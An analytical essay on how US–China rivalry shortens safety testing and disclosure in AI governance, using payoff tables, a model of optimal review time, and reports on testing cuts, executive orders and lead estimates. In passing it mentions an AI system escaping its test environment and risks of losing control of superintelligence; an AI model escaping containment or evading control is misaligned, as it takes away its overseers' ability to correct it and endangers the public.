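# How strategic rivalry shortens deliberation and reduces transparency in AI governance

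## The claim and the terms it depends on

Strategic rivalry is competition in which each side counts the other's gain as at least partly its own loss. In artificial intelligence, the leading case is the competition between the United States and China. The claim is that such rivalry makes both sides govern the technology worse by deciding faster, telling others less about what their systems can do, and settling for weaker evidence of safety. They do so because of perceived strategic advantage, meaning the benefit a side believes it would get from being ahead, whether or not the belief is true.

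Suppose a laboratory has just trained a system that finds software flaws better than any earlier one, and its engineers want six more months of tests before release. The directors, and the officials who follow the project, believe that their lead over a laboratory in the rival country is about four months (a lead is the time the follower would need to reach the leader's present capability). If they run all the tests, they expect the rival to release first. If they cut the tests short, they release a system without having fully looked for its failures. Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast coming changes* summarizes a recommendation by Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, that democracies must move fast to outpace autocracies yet carefully to avoid catastrophe, but this does not tell the laboratory how much of the six months of testing to do.

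### Three arguments

People who worry about rivalry often run three arguments together. The premises differ, and one argument can fail while the others stand. The argument about time goes like this:

1. Being first to a sufficiently powerful system would bring a large and lasting advantage.
2. The rival may build such a system soon, and nobody knows exactly when.
3. Every month of further testing is a month in which the rival may get there first.
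4. The harm that testing would prevent is smaller, or less likely, than the harm of coming second.
5. So each side should test for less time than it otherwise would.

The argument depends heavily on the fourth premise, which often goes unstated. Critics have mostly attacked the first. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum deny that the winner would obviously gain a decisive advantage, and add that fear of a rival gaining one is as much a reason to cooperate as to speed up. The second premise is also open to doubt. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe an American narrative in which the race is already under way, but they judge that China "does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence" (AI far more capable than people).

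The argument justifies haste only if its premises are true, but it can explain haste as long as decision makers believe them. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis argues that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which can differ from how vulnerable they are. His example is the American dispute over a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country was secure enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought that if the Soviets got the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". A side that feels this vulnerable may act against its rival's programme instead of speeding up its own. Such action is preventive if the aim is to strike before the rival grows stronger, and pre-emptive if the rival's own attack seems imminent.

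The argument about disclosure has a different starting point:

1. A description of what a system can do gives a rival something useful, such as proof that a result is achievable or a hint about where the system is weak.
2. Information meant for one audience tends to reach others, the rival among them.
3. What helps the rival hurts the side that disclosed it.
4. The benefits of disclosure, such as outside scrutiny and public trust, do not make up for that loss.
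5. So each side should tell fewer people less.

The third premise is the weak one here, because some information helps both sides, such as a report of how a system escaped its test environment. The US and Chinese governments seem to accept this in part. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and said they had agreed on a direct channel for serious incidents.

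The argument about caution turns on what each side can check:

1. A stricter safety standard slows down whoever keeps it.
2. Neither side can verify that the other keeps a similar standard.
3. If the other does not, the careful side loses ground and the danger from the careless side remains.
4. So restraint looks like a gift to the rival, and each side should relax its own.

American politicians used this reasoning openly in September 2026, after the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. According to the CBS News article *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that rushed regulation would mean losing the race to China, and President Trump wrote that only China was happy about the warnings. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment told CBS News that Beijing, in turn, regards calls to slow down as an American effort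 to assert technological dominance. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) calls the pattern the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which everyone professes support for responsible AI while deferring or weakening the concrete constraints. Statements like Johnson's show that politicians use the argument, but not that anyone lowered a standard because of it, since a politician who dislikes regulation for other reasons also has good reason to mention China.

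### What the terms mean

The decision window is the period in which a decision can still change the outcome. For the laboratory, it opens when the engineers learn what they have built and closes when they irreversibly release the system or the rival's release makes their choice irrelevant. Deliberation time is the part of that window people spend testing, consulting and weighing options. If the window lasts four months and the system sits for three of them waiting for a signature, deliberation time is one month. The other three months are delay, since nobody learns anything more during them.

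Rivalry could shorten the window for deliberation, or it could lead people to use less of it. Rapid AI progress can also shorten the window without any rivalry. Amodei observes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that within four years AI models went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while political institutions moved no faster than before. Even a government with no foreign competitor would have trouble keeping up.

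Capability disclosure means telling a named audience what a system can do. The audience may be the public, a regulator, an ally or the rival, so calling a laboratory "transparent" is incomplete without saying to whom. Disclosure is different from open release, though people often confuse them. In an open release, a developer publishes a model's weights, the numerical parameters that let others run it. A laboratory can brief a regulator in full on a system that it never releases. It can also publish weights without having tested for dangerous abilities, so that outsiders have the system but still don't know what it can do. Without disclosure, a rival has to learn about changes in the other side's development by other means, and the monitoring lag is the delay between such a change and the rival's learning of it. AI is hard to monitor because, as Rendall and colleagues note, it can't be easily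 counted, unlike planes or missiles.

A norm of caution is a shared expectation about how much evidence of safety a developer needs before developing or deploying a system. The norm does not set a speed, so a developer that gathers strong evidence quickly and then releases has followed it. Letting a project stall for lack of money does not count as caution. Pacing is narrower and means holding back capability development so that safety work can keep up.

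### Whether a side would race against a rival that had stopped

The three arguments describe pressures, but whether these produce a race that neither side can leave depends on what each would do if it knew the other had stopped. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, has standard models of the possible cases. In the tables below, each side either holds back or races. The first number in each cell ranks the outcome for side A and the second for side B, from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

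The prisoner's dilemma has this form:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whatever B does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back and 2 instead of 1 if B races. A would therefore race even if it learned that B had stopped. B is in the same position, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

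In the stag hunt, which comes from Rousseau, hunters who cooperate catch a stag and eat well. If one of them runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Only two numbers on each side have swapped. Mutual restraint is now both players' first choice, and A races only if it expects B to race, so it would stop if it knew that B had stopped. Both holding back and both racing are stable outcomes, and the players' expectations of each other determine which one they reach.

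The security dilemma is a situation in which steps one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe. Jervis treats it as a further difficulty that states have and Rousseau's hunters do not. It has no payoff table of its own, but one can draw the game that a wary state fears it is in. Suppose that both sides really have stag hunt preferences, and that A suspects B of having the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma:

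| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

In this game B always races, so A must race too, and mutual restraint is no longer stable. A then speeds up its programme purely for protection. B, which had the same suspicion about A, takes this as confirmation. Each would have stopped if it had known that the other would, but neither could know.

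How much doubt about a rival it takes to make a side race depends on the stakes. Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to superintelligence is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both sides hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone (their table prints the column player's payoff first). With these payoffs, a side does better to hold back if it thinks the chance of its rival racing is below about 89 per cent. If the payoff for holding back alone falls from 0 to −80, that threshold drops to about 9 per cent. This is why Jervis regards fear of being exploited as the strongest driver of the security dilemma.

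Doubt can also cause an arms race that almost nobody wants. In the model that Baliga and Sjöström (2004) present in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, almost every player would most prefer that nobody arm. A few are "dominant strategy hawks", the term in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* for players who arm whatever the other side does. Players who are nearly indifferent between arming and not arming then arm for fear of meeting a hawk, players slightly less inclined to arm do so for fear of them, and so on. *Arms Races and Negotiations* shows that even an arbitrarily small chance of a hawk can make the race certain. But it also shows that if that chance is small enough and the players can talk first, there is an equilibrium in which a race almost never happens, even though the talk doesn't bind them or directly affect their payoffs.

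Analysts disagree about which game the United States and China are playing. Alex Capri of the National University of Singapore, whom CBS News quotes, calls it a prisoner's dilemma in which each side accelerates "to avoid falling victim to the other". But that defensive motive fits a stag hunt equally well. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side must also want to get ahead of a rival that has stopped. A calculation by Katzke and Futerman shows why the difference matters. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of it. If it refrains, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. So it builds. If it knew that China had stopped, the 20 per cent would fall to zero and it would refrain. But the calculation gives no value to American dominance for its own sake,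 and a government that valued dominance highly enough would build even if China had stopped.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) builds this test into a formal model. Two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, an assumption based on expert surveys. If losing control would cost a state more than its "cooperation threshold", it pauses provided that its rival does too. Above a separate threshold, it pauses even if its rival races. This gives four possible situations: both states find it rational to pause, both find it rational to race, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up, or the two are in a stag hunt, where each pauses only if the other does. A smaller prize for the winner lowers the thresholds, and racing is hardest to avoid when the states are nearly level. The paper is a preprint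 and has not been peer reviewed. Roussel and colleagues also note that states' choices depend on the cost their leaders perceive.

A race may fit none of the three payoff tables. In each round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two players who both cut corners do better than two who are both careful, an ordering that game theorists call Deadlock. The game becomes a dilemma only because the risk of disaster accumulates. Over the whole game, two careful players expect 59 points each, while two careless ones each expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster. Two careful players therefore expect the higher score once the maximum risk passes about 13 per cent. *The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* also contains the objection that the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt are usually inadequate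 models of conflict between states, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences people ascribe to it. The tables help identify what one would have to find out about each government, but they are not evidence about either government.

Governments may never consider whether both sides could hold back. Jervis cites a 1903 British army memorandum on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared three cases, in which only Britain built, only Russia built, or both built, and concluded that Britain should build, but he left out the case in which neither did. Some precautions, though, may be worth taking whatever the rival does. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment has proposed "AI safety in parallel", in which each country reduces the risks for its own security without waiting for an agreement.

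### Who the rivals are

The United States and China compete with each other, and so do the companies within each country. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta are rivals under American law. In China, Alibaba, for example, has announced a roadmap towards superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, a figure that Roussel and colleagues take from the American Enterprise Institute. Estimates of the American companies' lead vary, and opinions differ on whether "arms race" is the right name for these rivalries as a whole.

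Commercial competition and rivalry between states can produce the same behaviour for different reasons. If China abandoned AI tomorrow, OpenAI and Anthropic would still want each other's customers. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect market pressure alone to push firms towards deploying systems that nobody has properly verified, because the firm keeps the gains and society carries much of the risk. So when a laboratory shortens its tests the week after a domestic competitor's launch, we learn little about rivalry between states. Company leaders also have reason to blur the distinction. Rendall and colleagues record that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has stressed the importance of "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals". He may well believe this, but it also serves Meta's interests.

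The remedies differ too. A government can impose one testing rule on every company in its territory, so that no domestic competitor gains by skipping the tests. No higher authority can impose such a rule on the United States and China, or enforce any agreement between them. When Xi Jinping and Trump met in Shenzhen in November 2026, Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, while Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards, though, that the two presidents had agreed on keeping humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

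## How fear of a rival's arrival shortens the time to decide

The laboratory with a four-month lead has to weigh the risk of missing a fault against the risk of releasing late. A small model with invented numbers illustrates how fear of being late shortens the laboratory's review. The months in the model are not estimates for any real system.

### A model of when to stop testing

Suppose a developer reviews a finished system for t months and then releases it. Without review, the release would cause a disaster with probability p₀. Review finds and fixes faults, which lowers the probability to p₀·e^(−kt), where k measures how fast review reduces the risk. The developer believes a rival may release first, at a rate of h per month. If h is 0.02, the rival has about a 2 per cent chance of releasing in any month, and the average wait is 50 months. The developer gets W if it releases first without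 a disaster, −L if its release causes one, and B if the rival releases first. The gap W − B is the perceived strategic advantage.

The chance that the rival has not arrived by month t is e^(−ht), so the expected value of reviewing for t months is

V(t) = e^(−ht) · [W − p₀·e^(−kt)·(W + L)] + (1 − e^(−ht)) · B

The first months of review remove a lot of risk and later months remove less, while the rival's chance of arriving in the next month stays the same. At some point another month of testing costs more than it saves. Setting the derivative of V to zero gives that point, the best review time:

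t* = (1/k) · ln[ (h + k)·p₀·(W + L) / (h·(W − B)) ]

If the formula gives a negative number, the developer does best to release at once. The table uses k = 0.2 (each month of testing removes about 18 per cent of the remaining risk), p₀ = 0.3, W = 100 and L = 400.

| Rate of rival's arrival (h) | Value of coming second (B) | Best review time | Accepted risk of disaster | Chance that the rival arrives during the review |
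|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0 | 14 months | 1.8% | 24% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 7.5 months | 6.7% | 53% |
| 0.1 | −100 | 4 months | 13.3% | 33% |

The first two rows differ only in the rival's expected arrival, which is 50 months away in the first and 10 in the second. With the rival closer, the developer shortens its review by almost half and accepts more than three times the risk. In the third row the rival is no closer, but the developer fears coming second more, so it releases with a greater than one-in-eight chance of disaster.

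The accepted risk is h(W − B) / [(h + k)(W + L)], which does not depend on p₀. A developer that finds its system more dangerous than it thought will therefore test for longer, but only until the risk falls to the same level as before. Faster testing lowers the accepted risk. If k doubles to 0.4 in the second row, the best review time falls to 5 months and the accepted risk falls to 4 per cent, so a shorter review is not always less careful.

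The model also shows what one must assume to justify skipping review. The "Regulation Sacrifice" rests on the view that an extra month of speed always does more for national security than oversight could do by reducing risk. If second place is worth nothing (B = 0), the best review time stays above two months however close the rival is, because an earlier release would be worse on average than losing. With B = −100, it falls to zero only when h is 0.6 or more, meaning that the rival is expected in under two months. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* criticises the "Regulation Sacrifice" view and disputes the size of the prize for coming first, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. If second place were worth 80 instead of 0, a developer with h = 0.1 would do best to test for more than 15 months.

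Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if its abilities grew extremely fast, and that people would be most likely to lose control of it in that case. Someone who lowers B to −100 because they expect such an advantage should therefore also raise p₀ or L. If L rises from 400 to 900, the best review time returns to 7.5 months and the accepted risk to 6.7 per cent, the same values as before B was lowered.

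### False alarms and spirals

Both h and B are beliefs. Suppose the rival is really 50 months away on average, but the developer reads in an intelligence report that it is 10 months away. The developer cuts its review from 14 months to 7.5, as it would if the report were true. This false alarm lowers its true expected payoff from about 69 to 57. The opposite mistake lowers the payoff by almost as much, since a developer that thinks its rival is 50 months away when it is really 10 gets about 22 instead of 31. In the model, the developer therefore has no general reason to ignore alarming reports. Bystanders with no stake in who wins are worse off when the developer is alarmed, because they share in a disaster but not in the prize, and the alarm raises the risk at release from 1.8 to 6.7 per cent.

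Beliefs about B can be more extreme than any in the table. According to CBS News, Senator Ted Cruz said in September 2026 that if there were going to be killer robots, "I'd rather they be American killer robots than Chinese killer robots". Taken literally, the remark means that a Chinese disaster would be worse than an American one. A side that thought coming second would make such a disaster certain would put B below −400, and with h = 0.1 its best review time would be zero.

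Each side's haste also gives the other a reason to hurry, even when neither misjudges the other. Suppose two developers have both finished building, and each expects the other to release, on average, when the other's review ends. Both initially expect that to take ten months. With B = 0, one developer cuts its review to 7.5 months, the other responds by cutting to 6.6, and both reviews eventually settle at just under 6. With B = −100, the first developer cuts its review to 4 months, the other cuts to 1.5, and the first then drops its review entirely.

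The spiral is strong here because both sides have only testing left. If each still had three years of building to do, a developer that cut its review from 14 months to 7.5 would bring its expected arrival forward from 50 months to about 43, and its rival would shorten its own review by less than three weeks. One developer's cuts in testing should therefore prompt cuts by the other mainly when both are close to release, or believe they are.

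### Testing periods before release

The best-known evidence of shorter reviews comes from a *Financial Times* report of April 2025 about OpenAI. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that evaluators had six months with GPT-4 in 2023, but two years later had only days, sometimes less than a week. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), the newspaper's sources were eight people familiar with the matter. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also describes a fall from months to days. All of these articles rely on the same investigation of one company, so they are not separate pieces of evidence.

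Better tools don't seem to explain the change, because the *Financial Times* described testing as less thorough, with fewer resources. In principle, better tools could provide the same assurance in less time, as in the example where k doubles.

The cause is harder to establish. City AM names three American companies, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, as the competitors OpenAI wanted to stay ahead of. TechBriefly's *OpenAI rushes AI testing, raises safety concerns* (2025) adds the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose models anyone can download. But DeepSeek is a commercial rival too, and OpenAI's managers could fear losing customers to it without considering the balance of power between the United States and China.

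In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, signed pre-release testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with OpenAI and Anthropic. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that the centre had already run more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models.

The White House drafted an executive order to set how long the government could have access to an AI model before launch. Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*, report that one version allowed up to 90 days and that some companies preferred about 14. Trump called off the signing on 21 May, hours before the ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was leading China and that he did not want to "get in the way of that lead", according to Binkley (2026), in *Trump says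 he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*. In the order he signed on 2 June, he asked companies for up to 30 days of access.

The president cited China and the review period fell by two-thirds, which seems to fit the mechanism, but companies had their own reasons to want a short review. Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order* relays a *Washington Post* account in which Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks pressed Trump at the last minute, warning that the order could slow a technology the American economy had come to depend on. Trump's own words also fit the model badly. He spoke of being ahead, and a side that thinks its rival is far behind has a low h and more time for testing. His remark makes more sense if he thought the lead existed only because nobody had slowed the companies down. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial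 Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) makes a similar point in the order's opening section, crediting American leadership partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation.

The same order also created a review that had not existed in this form. In *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, Cameron (2026) calls this a major shift from a laissez-faire approach and traces the earlier draft partly to Mythos, an Anthropic system that the company considered too dangerous to release publicly. In the model, bad news about a system raises p₀ and lengthens the review even when the rival is as close as before, which seems to have happened here.

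Thirty days is the maximum, and a company may offer less or nothing. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes the clause that rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity* suggests that participation may still be nearly compulsory, because a company that refuses risks its reputation and invites national security scrutiny.

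In November 2026, *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposed a minimum wait before developers use a new version of a model internally for anything but safety testing. Developers would file a fingerprint of each version with an auditor to start the wait, which would be 10 days at first and might rise to 90. The rule would bind domestic competitors but not foreign developers. annawang also expects the faults of more capable models to take longer to surface, which means a lower k in the mathematical model. If k is 0.1 in the second row of the table, the best review time rises to 11 months, but the accepted risk still rises to 10 per cent.

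The length of a review period is also a poor guide to how many reviewers get access to a model. On 22 September OpenAI and Anthropic launched several new models. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share them with Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had tested them. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. When reviewers have to take turns before a fixed launch date, the second has only the time left after the first finishes.

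### The Pentagon's thirty-day deadline

In an AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026, the US defence secretary, now called the Secretary of War, tells senior leaders that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "speed wins" (Department of War, 2026). He wants the latest commercial models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying models. His staff must report each month how fast the main projects deploy, and a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive any requirement not set by statute.

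The memorandum's argument about time depends most on its assertion that coming second would do more harm than testing would prevent. The Secretary writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he estimates neither risk. He also doesn't say whether "alignment" means AI systems doing what their users intend or offices agreeing with one another. The memorandum also calls for eliminating "blockers to" a list of things that includes test and evaluation. This more likely means that testing is itself an obstacle, because the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", though it could mean removing whatever delays testing.

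The 30 days start at public release, by which time the developer has run its own tests and the government may have had its month to scrutinize the model. They have to cover only the checks that the military alone can do, for uses the developer never tested. The memorandum is an order, so it does not show whether anyone met the deadline.

FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) describes the strategy more favourably, as a plausible way to leapfrog China by "out-cycling" it, which means learning faster, integrating faster and more quickly replacing what does not work. On this view, early use is a kind of testing, which the model leaves out because all its review happens before release. The argument works well for faults that show up quickly and that soldiers can report and engineers can fix, but not for a rare fault that causes a disaster the first time it appears.

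Rules for using the systems move on a slower schedule. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Secretary 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, and required a review every year after that because AI changes so quickly. Its stated aim is "deliberate adoption". If the department keeps to both timetables, units could replace their models several times between one review of the directive and the next. (These are peacetime schedules; in a military crisis, leaders may have only minutes.)

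### Fast progress as a competing cause

The unclassified text of the January memorandum mentions adversaries but never names China. Alongside the 30-day deadline, it cites the speed at which the models improve, which would be a reason for haste even without a rival. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need. In January 2026 it estimated that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with roughly every seven months over the whole period since 2019. If the faster trend held, by the time a system finished a 14-month review, newer ones would be able to handle tasks nearly thirty times as long.

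In the model, the risk of obsolescence has the same effect as the risk of a rival's arrival. Suppose nobody else is building anything, but each month there is some chance that the developer's own next system will make the present one worthless. That chance replaces h in the formula, with B = 0. An observer therefore can't tell from a short review whether the developer was thinking of a rival or of obsolescence.

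Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that a record-holding model kept its lead for a median of about seven weeks. If rivals arrive at that rate, h is about 0.43, and with B = 0 the best review time falls to just under 4 months. But such a short lead also gives a developer less reason to rush. A developer that loses a record still has its system and its customers, so B, the value of second place, may be far above 0. With B = 80 and the same h, the best review time is about 12 months. Rapid turnover therefore shortens review by bringing the next rival closer, but lengthens it by reducing the benefit of arriving first. The first effect is larger only if people still believe in a lasting advantage, which the turnover gives them reason to doubt.

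To separate the two causes, one would look for a review that changed after news about a rival while the technology stayed the same. The executive order is the closest example. Only twelve days passed between the cancelled signing and the actual one, so progress in AI is unlikely to explain the cut from 90 days to 30, but the effects of rivalry and lobbying remain hard to separate. A clearer case would be a developer or government that shortened its tests after hearing an alarming report about the other side, with no domestic competitor pressing it to do so.

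Rivalry and the pace of technical development are not independent causes. Fear of China is one reason Americans give for developing AI faster, and faster development leaves everyone less time to decide. An analyst who subtracted the effect of technical pace and attributed only the remainder to rivalry would underestimate rivalry's effect.

### Haste for systems, patience for rules

American politicians have mostly used a rival's approach as a reason to delay decisions about AI rules, though it ought to shorten those decisions as it does others. In March 2026 Speaker Johnson told a forum of lawmakers and investors that Congress had a duty to "move at the speed that victory demands" (Fox News, *Johnson says US will win AI race*). On 13 September, when the heads of leading AI companies were asking for a slower pace, he wanted Congress to take its time. He said that it must resist "some sort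 of emergency moratorium" and that "It's got to be done right" (Phifer, 2026, *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead*). He again cited China, which he said "will overlap us" if the government stepped in (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*).

The two positions can be consistent. A law binds every company at once and is hard to repeal, and one written in a hurry may regulate outdated technology. A developer can withdraw a bad model within hours. On this view, companies can decide quickly but Congress should not, because its mistakes last longer.

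Nobody can recall a model whose weights are public or stolen, or undo an attack that it has already carried out. Congress also has limited time to decide, because a law cannot prevent harm that has already happened. Anyone who hurries because they think powerful systems are months away has to accept that the harm may be months away too. Johnson could reply that the proposed rules would do damage however long Congress worked on them, but that is an objection to the rules themselves, and more time would not answer it.

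Extra time also helps only if someone uses it to deliberate. In September, a group of Democratic lawmakers asked Johnson to postpone the coming recess so that Congress could pass AI safeguards. Congress could have used those weeks to hold hearings and draft bills, whereas a recess would only delay a decision. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, describes Congress as divided and inactive on AI and thinks significant legislation is unlikely before a major incident.

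The executive branch has shown that it can work faster. Trump's June order called for a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, and officials finished it by the August deadline (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Their task was easier than Congress's would be, since the tests are voluntary and a company that thinks them badly designed can decline to take part.

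## Whether a longer lead buys time for caution

The developer in the mathematical model tests for longer when its rival is further behind. If real laboratories behave the same way, setting the rival back is one way to get more testing. Supporters of this idea think competing hard now protects deliberation later, because a side that is far ahead can stop and test without losing its lead.

Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper published in May 2026, makes the fullest case that a longer American lead over China would buy time for caution. If Chinese laboratories are level with American ones or just behind, Anthropic expects companies in both countries to release sooner and skip prudent tests, and governments to put off regulation for fear of falling behind. If American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, it argues, a capability that appears in the United States in 2028 would not reach China until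 2029 or 2030, which would give democracies "breathing room" to set rules. Anthropic also thinks safety talks with China would go best if the American advantage were large.

To build such a lead, Anthropic asks the US government to stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of American chips in foreign data centres, and leaks in the controls on chipmaking equipment. It also asks the government to promote American AI abroad and to deter "distillation attacks", in which a laboratory opens thousands of fraudulent accounts with a competitor and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic also wants a lead because it fears that the Chinese Communist Party would use the best models for repression and military advantage. Someone can share that fear and still doubt that a lead would make anybody more careful.

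Amodei (2026) addresses what to do with the time gained, which none of these requests does. In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he asks companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He believes that spending "an extra year or two" making models safe before they reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the risk. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he backs restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and action against distillation to keep China from taking the lead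 in the meantime.

*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, objects that the essay asks the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than pacing slows the United States, which is partly a quantitative question.

### How long the lead is

Analysts usually measure the gap between American and Chinese AI by how long Chinese models take to match American models' scores. Epoch AI finds an average of about seven months, according to *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months across dozens of tests, and quotes the former White House adviser David Sacks as saying six to nine. Amodei wrote in November that American laboratories are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead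 of Chinese models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

These figures are close, but they may share an error. Epoch dates a model by its public release, and ChinaTalk points out that Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese laboratories tend to rush theirs out, so it adds two months to the American lead. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

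Epoch also estimated in May 2026 that open models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed private ones by about four months. This doesn't measure the gap between two countries. China may be closer than the estimate suggests if a Chinese laboratory keeps its best model private, as Anthropic says more of them now do, or further behind if the best open model comes from another country. If the best open model is Chinese, China can't be further behind than that model, so the difference between four months and seven would have to come from the tests or the period that Epoch used.

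The lead also varies by skill. According to ChinaTalk, China is closest in agentic coding, where a model writes and runs software with little supervision. Carelessness may also be most dangerous here, because such a model can help build its successor or break into other people's systems. An American government that planned around the average lead of seven months could therefore have less time than it expected to be careful with agentic coding.

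A lead in models may also matter less than a lead in using them. The Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) describes a Chinese plan to stay one or two years behind in models while putting them into robots, drones and weapons faster. Anthropic concedes that faster adoption could outweigh the disadvantage of weaker models.

### How much delay a lead can pay for

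Suppose the leader is L months ahead, in months of progress at the usual rate, and slows to half speed while the follower keeps its pace. Each month, the leader gains half a month of delay and loses half a month of lead. If it stopped completely, it would gain a full month of delay and lose a full month of lead each month. In both cases, the leader has gained L months of delay by the time the follower catches up.

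A seven-month lead therefore allows at most seven months of delay, while Amodei hopes for a year or two. To gain that much time in this way, the United States would need a lead of a year or two, which Anthropic hopes it will have by 2028.

The calculation changes if the follower slows down as well. Let the leader move at a fraction f of its usual speed and the follower at a fraction g, with g larger than f. The delay gained before they draw level is then

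D = L · (1 − f) / (g − f)

If the leader slows to half speed and the follower to three-quarters speed, the seven-month lead lasts 28 months, by which time the leader is 14 months behind where it would have been at full speed. If both slow to half speed, the lead never runs out. The argument for using a lead to slow down therefore depends heavily on how much an American slowdown would also slow China.

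ChinaTalk thinks an American slowdown would slow China a good deal too, because Chinese laboratories have been "drafting" behind American ones, as a cyclist rides behind another to save effort. They train on the answers of American models, a practice called distillation, adopt methods that American companies have already proven, and buy training data months later at a fraction of the price. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, has estimated how much distillation contributes. It estimates that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should put them about 13 months ahead, and that distillation closes about half of that gap, or 6.5 months. Evidence on distillation is scarce, so IFP calibrated its estimate on a few cases, such as experiments with DeepSeek's R1 model.

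The same estimate suggests that limits on computing power would shorten the American lead less than one might expect. Capability has grown with each multiplication of computing power, and a 16-fold advantage is four doublings. If each doubling adds the same amount of time, American laboratories that gave up half their computing power would lose just over three months of their 13-month lead. Astral Codex Ten more optimistically estimates that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, while IFP's figures would imply about 11 months.

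If American companies had to test each model for another six months before public release, Chinese laboratories would have to wait six months longer for something to copy, and ChinaTalk expects the true gap to hold or even widen. But the companies would keep improving their models internally, so the rule would give more time to prevent misuse by customers and do less about a model that causes harm inside the laboratory.

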